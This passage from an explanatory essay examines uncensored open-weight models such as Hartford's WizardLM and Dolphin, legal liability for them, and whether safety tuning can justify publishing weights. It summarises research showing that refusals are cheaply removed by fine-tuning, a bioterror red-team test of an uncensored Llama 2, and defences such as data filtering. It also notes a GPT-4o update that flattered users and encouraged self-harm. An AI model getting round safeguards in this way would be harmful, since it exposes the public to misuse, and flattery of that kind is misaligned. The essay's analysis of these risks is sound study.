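No court in the United States or the European Union appears to have ruled on a developer who removed refusals from an open model. The nearest US cases involve companies running chatbots. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a federal court in Florida let product liability and wrongful death claims proceed against the developer of Character.AI in May 2025, after a user's suicide. Character.AI and Google have settled several suits since January 2026, leaving the larger questions open. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court also let claims proceed against Google, for supplying specialised computing infrastructure. Hartford's role differs from Google's because he posts files for anyone to download rather than helping one particular company.

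*California AB 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault, so Hartford could argue that the user was responsible. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, but this has only been proposed.

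Europe's AI Act places few duties on people like Hartford. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hartford trained his smallest WizardLM in about 26 hours on four graphics processors, which is far below that threshold.

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products marketed after December 8, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, also counts as a manufacturer. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A contract cannot exclude that liability either, so a notice on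 a model card would not be enough to escape it.

A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, and the European Union specifies that information itself is not a product. It is unclear how courts will apply that to a chatbot's answer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that Hartford gave away as a hobby would probably qualify, but one he released for free as part of a business would not. A new model like the one Venice.ai commissioned for its paying customers would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

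## If safety tuning is easily removed, can it justify publishing model weights?

Hartford could not have trained WizardLM-Uncensored without the weights of Meta's LLaMA. Some critics therefore direct their argument at the companies that publish weights, not at the people who modify them. They reject what we can call the open-release bargain, the view that publishing a model's weights is acceptable because safety tuning comes with them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

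1. People defend the release of a model by pointing to its safety tuning.
2. Anyone with the weights can remove the safety tuning cheaply.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public.
4. So we should decide whether to publish a model by asking what it could do without its safety tuning.

The conclusion doesn't rule out publishing model weights, since a weak model might pass this test without any safety tuning. A very capable model might fail it even if its developer had carefully trained it to refuse.

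### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk. They accepted that open models help research and competition. But they argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors".

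That is the third premise. The senators complained that LLaMA had too little protection to begin with. They did not argue the second premise, that safety tuning is easy to remove. In their example, LLaMA wrote a message asking for money from someone posing as the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. LLaMA was a base model, so this mostly shows that Meta had not trained it to refuse. A reader of the senators' letter could reasonably conclude that Meta should add safety tuning next time, which is close to the open-release bargain. Meta released its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 with a safety-tuned chat version.

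Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made the full argument later that year in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They noted that developers published uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 2 model within two days of its release. To see what difference refusals made, they asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and question both Meta's chat version of the largest Llama 2 model and Spicyboros, an uncensored version by a developer other than Hartford. The chat version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicyboros nearly always tried to help. No participant got everything they needed in the one to three hours allowed, although one came very close.

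Their cost estimates support the second premise. Renting enough computing power to train the largest Llama 2 would cost roughly $3 million to $6 million, but making Spicyboros from it cost about $200.

The experiment is weaker evidence about danger. Participants could also search the web, and no group worked without a model, so it doesn't show how much Spicyboros helped beyond a search engine. Gopal and colleagues replied that people are more likely to act when a plan looks easy and feasible. They also conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but predicted that future models would. The 2026 trial with laboratory novices found no clear sign that the leading models of mid-2025 had reached that point, though it was too small to rule that out.

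### What Qi and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence that safety tuning is easy to remove comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

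Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. The developers had used thousands of examples or more to teach these models to refuse. Qi and colleagues infer that safety tuning makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

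Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety tuning, though less. After training on one widely used set of ordinary instructions, Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. This matters to the case for publishing weights because it affects people who never meant to remove the safety tuning. A company that adapts a chat model for tutoring could lose some of the protection it relied on, and might not notice.

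These figures describe two models from 2023, and an AI model did the grading. A 5 means the answer broke the usage policy and gave the user what they asked for, not that the instructions would have worked. Qi and colleagues say that judging how realistic or serious the harms are would take experts in each field.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it let customers fine-tune the model on its computers, and its checks did not stop the researchers from weakening the safety tuning. So keeping weights private does not by itself protect safety tuning. It does let the owner inspect customers' training data, test the altered model and withdraw access. The owner can also require customers to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the rate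 before fine-tuning. Meta can recommend the same precaution to people who download Llama, but it can't make them take it.

The real difference between open and closed models is therefore the third premise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not do with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

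Qi and colleagues suggested more research into safety mechanisms that are hard to remove, and licences that require safety checks after fine-tuning. They did not conclude that companies should stop publishing weights.

### Hartford's models had no safety tuning to remove

Qi and colleagues took finished chat models and undid their safety tuning. Their study is a poor basis for criticizing Hartford's 2023 work because he started with base models, which had no safety tuning to undo.

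Removing a model's safety tuning and starting from a base model that never had it give users much the same result, but the difference matters when judging whether safety tuning can justify publishing weights. Meta published Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, so a developer could do as Hartford had done and start from the base model. When a company publishes the base model too, developers can easily avoid its safety tuning, even if removing it were impossible.

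Hartford does not appear to have replied to Qi and colleagues, but their findings fit easily with the position he gave 404 Media. If safety tuning inside the weights is fragile, whoever hosts a model does need to add an alignment layer. The debate he published with GPT-4 was about his own essay.

### Who relies on safety tuning to defend release?

Hartford defends publishing weights on the grounds that people should control the software on their own computers. He has never argued that safety tuning makes publication safe. Even if the critics are right that safety tuning cannot justify publishing weights, their argument would not refute his defence.

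Other supporters of release don't rely on the bargain either. In *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts Qi and colleagues' main point. He calls safety tuning in published weights "a hollow approach protecting only liability rather than malicious use". He notes that developers use thousands of times less computing power on it than on the original training, so it will probably remain possible to undo. He still thinks companies should publish. He argues that Meta needs safety tuning for its own products and its cloud partners, and that responsibility should pass to anyone else who fine-tunes the model.

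Lambert is right that there are other reasons to publish. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model closely, small companies can build on it, and no single firm controls it. One can also argue that a particular model adds little marginal risk. These reasons don't depend on refusals, but they must outweigh the harm the model could do without refusals. The critics' conclusion therefore holds even if nobody claims that safety tuning alone justifies publishing the weights.

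Safety tuning is still worth having in a published model, because most people will never fine-tune a model. It is a reasonable defence against casual misuse and accidents, but a poor reason to publish a model that would be very dangerous in the hands of one determined group.

### If removal is cheap, what did Hartford add?

The critics' argument is hard to reconcile with other criticisms of Hartford. If anyone can remove safety tuning for a few dollars, a ready-made uncensored model saves its users only that much. But if such models make misuse much easier, removing refusals must be a real obstacle for many people, and safety tuning does more good than the critics say.

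Publishing an altered model can make a difference even if safety tuning is easy to remove. Fine-tuning is cheap for someone who knows how, but most people don't, and they can download a model from someone who does. A company's safety tuning therefore protects against unskilled users only until a skilled one publishes an altered version, which took two days for Llama 2. On this view, Hartford did add something, because he was one of the people who did the work for everyone else. Researchers at 10a Labs likewise attribute Dolphin's reach mainly to convenience.

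Hartford also made the work easier to repeat by publishing his filtered training data and step-by-step instructions along with the WizardLM models. The uncensored Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues cite was trained on an "unfiltered" Wizard-Vicuna dataset. Hartford had released an uncensored Wizard-Vicuna model two months earlier, so the developer of the uncensored Llama 2 may well have used his data. If so, his work helped shorten the time between a model's release and its first uncensored version.

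A new uncensored model now saves a user very little unless it is better in some other respect, because refusals have become much easier to remove. In 2023 Hartford needed about a day on four expensive processors. By May 2026, according to NPR, a person with a $400 laptop could remove refusals by entering two lines of instructions, sometimes in a few minutes. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose weights had been edited this way, up from about 600 in 2024.

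### "Nobody can stop this"

Hartford's broader reply is that uncensored models were coming anyway. He told Thompson that they would arrive just as the printing press and the car did, and that "nobody can stop this". He also wrote in his essay that "Even Google knows this is inevitable".

Even if others would have released uncensored models anyway, that doesn't justify Hartford's decision to release his. Someone who joins in looting a shop is still stealing, even if the other looters were certain to empty it. The prediction helps Hartford only if it shows that his taking part made no difference. But then he also made no difference to the novelists and curious readers he wanted to help, so he can't take credit for the benefits of his models while treating the harms as something that would have happened without him.

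He also allowed that people might have delayed the press or the car by "another decade or two". With AI, a delay like that would give researchers time to build defences. But Hartford's early releases did not bring uncensored models forward by anything close to ten years, since someone was already uncensoring Vicuna when he began. They more plausibly did so by a few weeks or months, which makes both their harm and their benefit fairly small.

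Whether anyone can stop uncensored models also depends on the model. Once LLaMA had leaked, somebody was bound to make a version that didn't refuse. But only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and each can choose not to publish the weights. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report from around July 2025, OpenAI had just delayed its open-weight model over safety concerns. One company's restraint may not achieve much, however, because, as CFG points out, another company can freely publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous.

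Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, has an argument that doesn't depend on uncensored models being inevitable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". That is a good reason to worry about a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask, but the argument is less persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities. Gopal and colleagues, who describe themselves as outspoken supporters of open technology, note that societies don't share access to nuclear reactors, even though open experimentation might improve them. Weidmann is also working to keep his tool available in case hosting sites take down altered models, so if uncensored models do prove impossible to stop, people like him will be partly responsible.

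### Have newer models become harder to alter?

Three years after Qi and colleagues published their findings, safety tuning is still easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, most of them ordinary releases and five with extra defences built in. For every model, at least one kind of alteration made it far more likely to answer harmful requests without greatly reducing its ability. The main test covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

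Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this slow and expensive. Developers of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps (small adjustments to the weights), but when other researchers test them, the best fail after several hundred. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it.

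A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models performed much worse on this subject but no worse on anything else the researchers measured. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as many as earlier defences withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

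Hartford's reply that the information is already there would no longer be entirely true if the base model were trained on filtered data. Training such a model never to refuse would reveal less, because it would contain less of that information. Filtering is also easier to reconcile with his views than refusals are, because a filtered model lacks the information rather than refusing its owner's request.

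However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, whereas removing toxic language does not. They also report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. It is hard to see how a developer could filter out fraud or harassment, since a model that can write a persuasive email can also write a dishonest one. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter out, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

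Developers can also test an altered version of a model before they publish it, as the critics' conclusion asks. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model as an attacker might and measuring what it could then do. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found such a test reported only for gpt-oss. The documentation for six families mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training to resist alteration. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. CFG wants release decisions to be based on testing, so that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. But a test before release can't anticipate every later technique for altering the model, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone finds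 a more effective one.

The remaining defence is to limit what hosting sites carry. NPR reports that Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". A restriction wouldn't affect copies already downloaded, but it could still matter a good deal because many developers choose whichever uncensored model is easiest to install. However, sites host so many models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Hugging Face's rule also might not cover Dolphin, since its developers present it as a general-purpose assistant and leave the purpose to the user.
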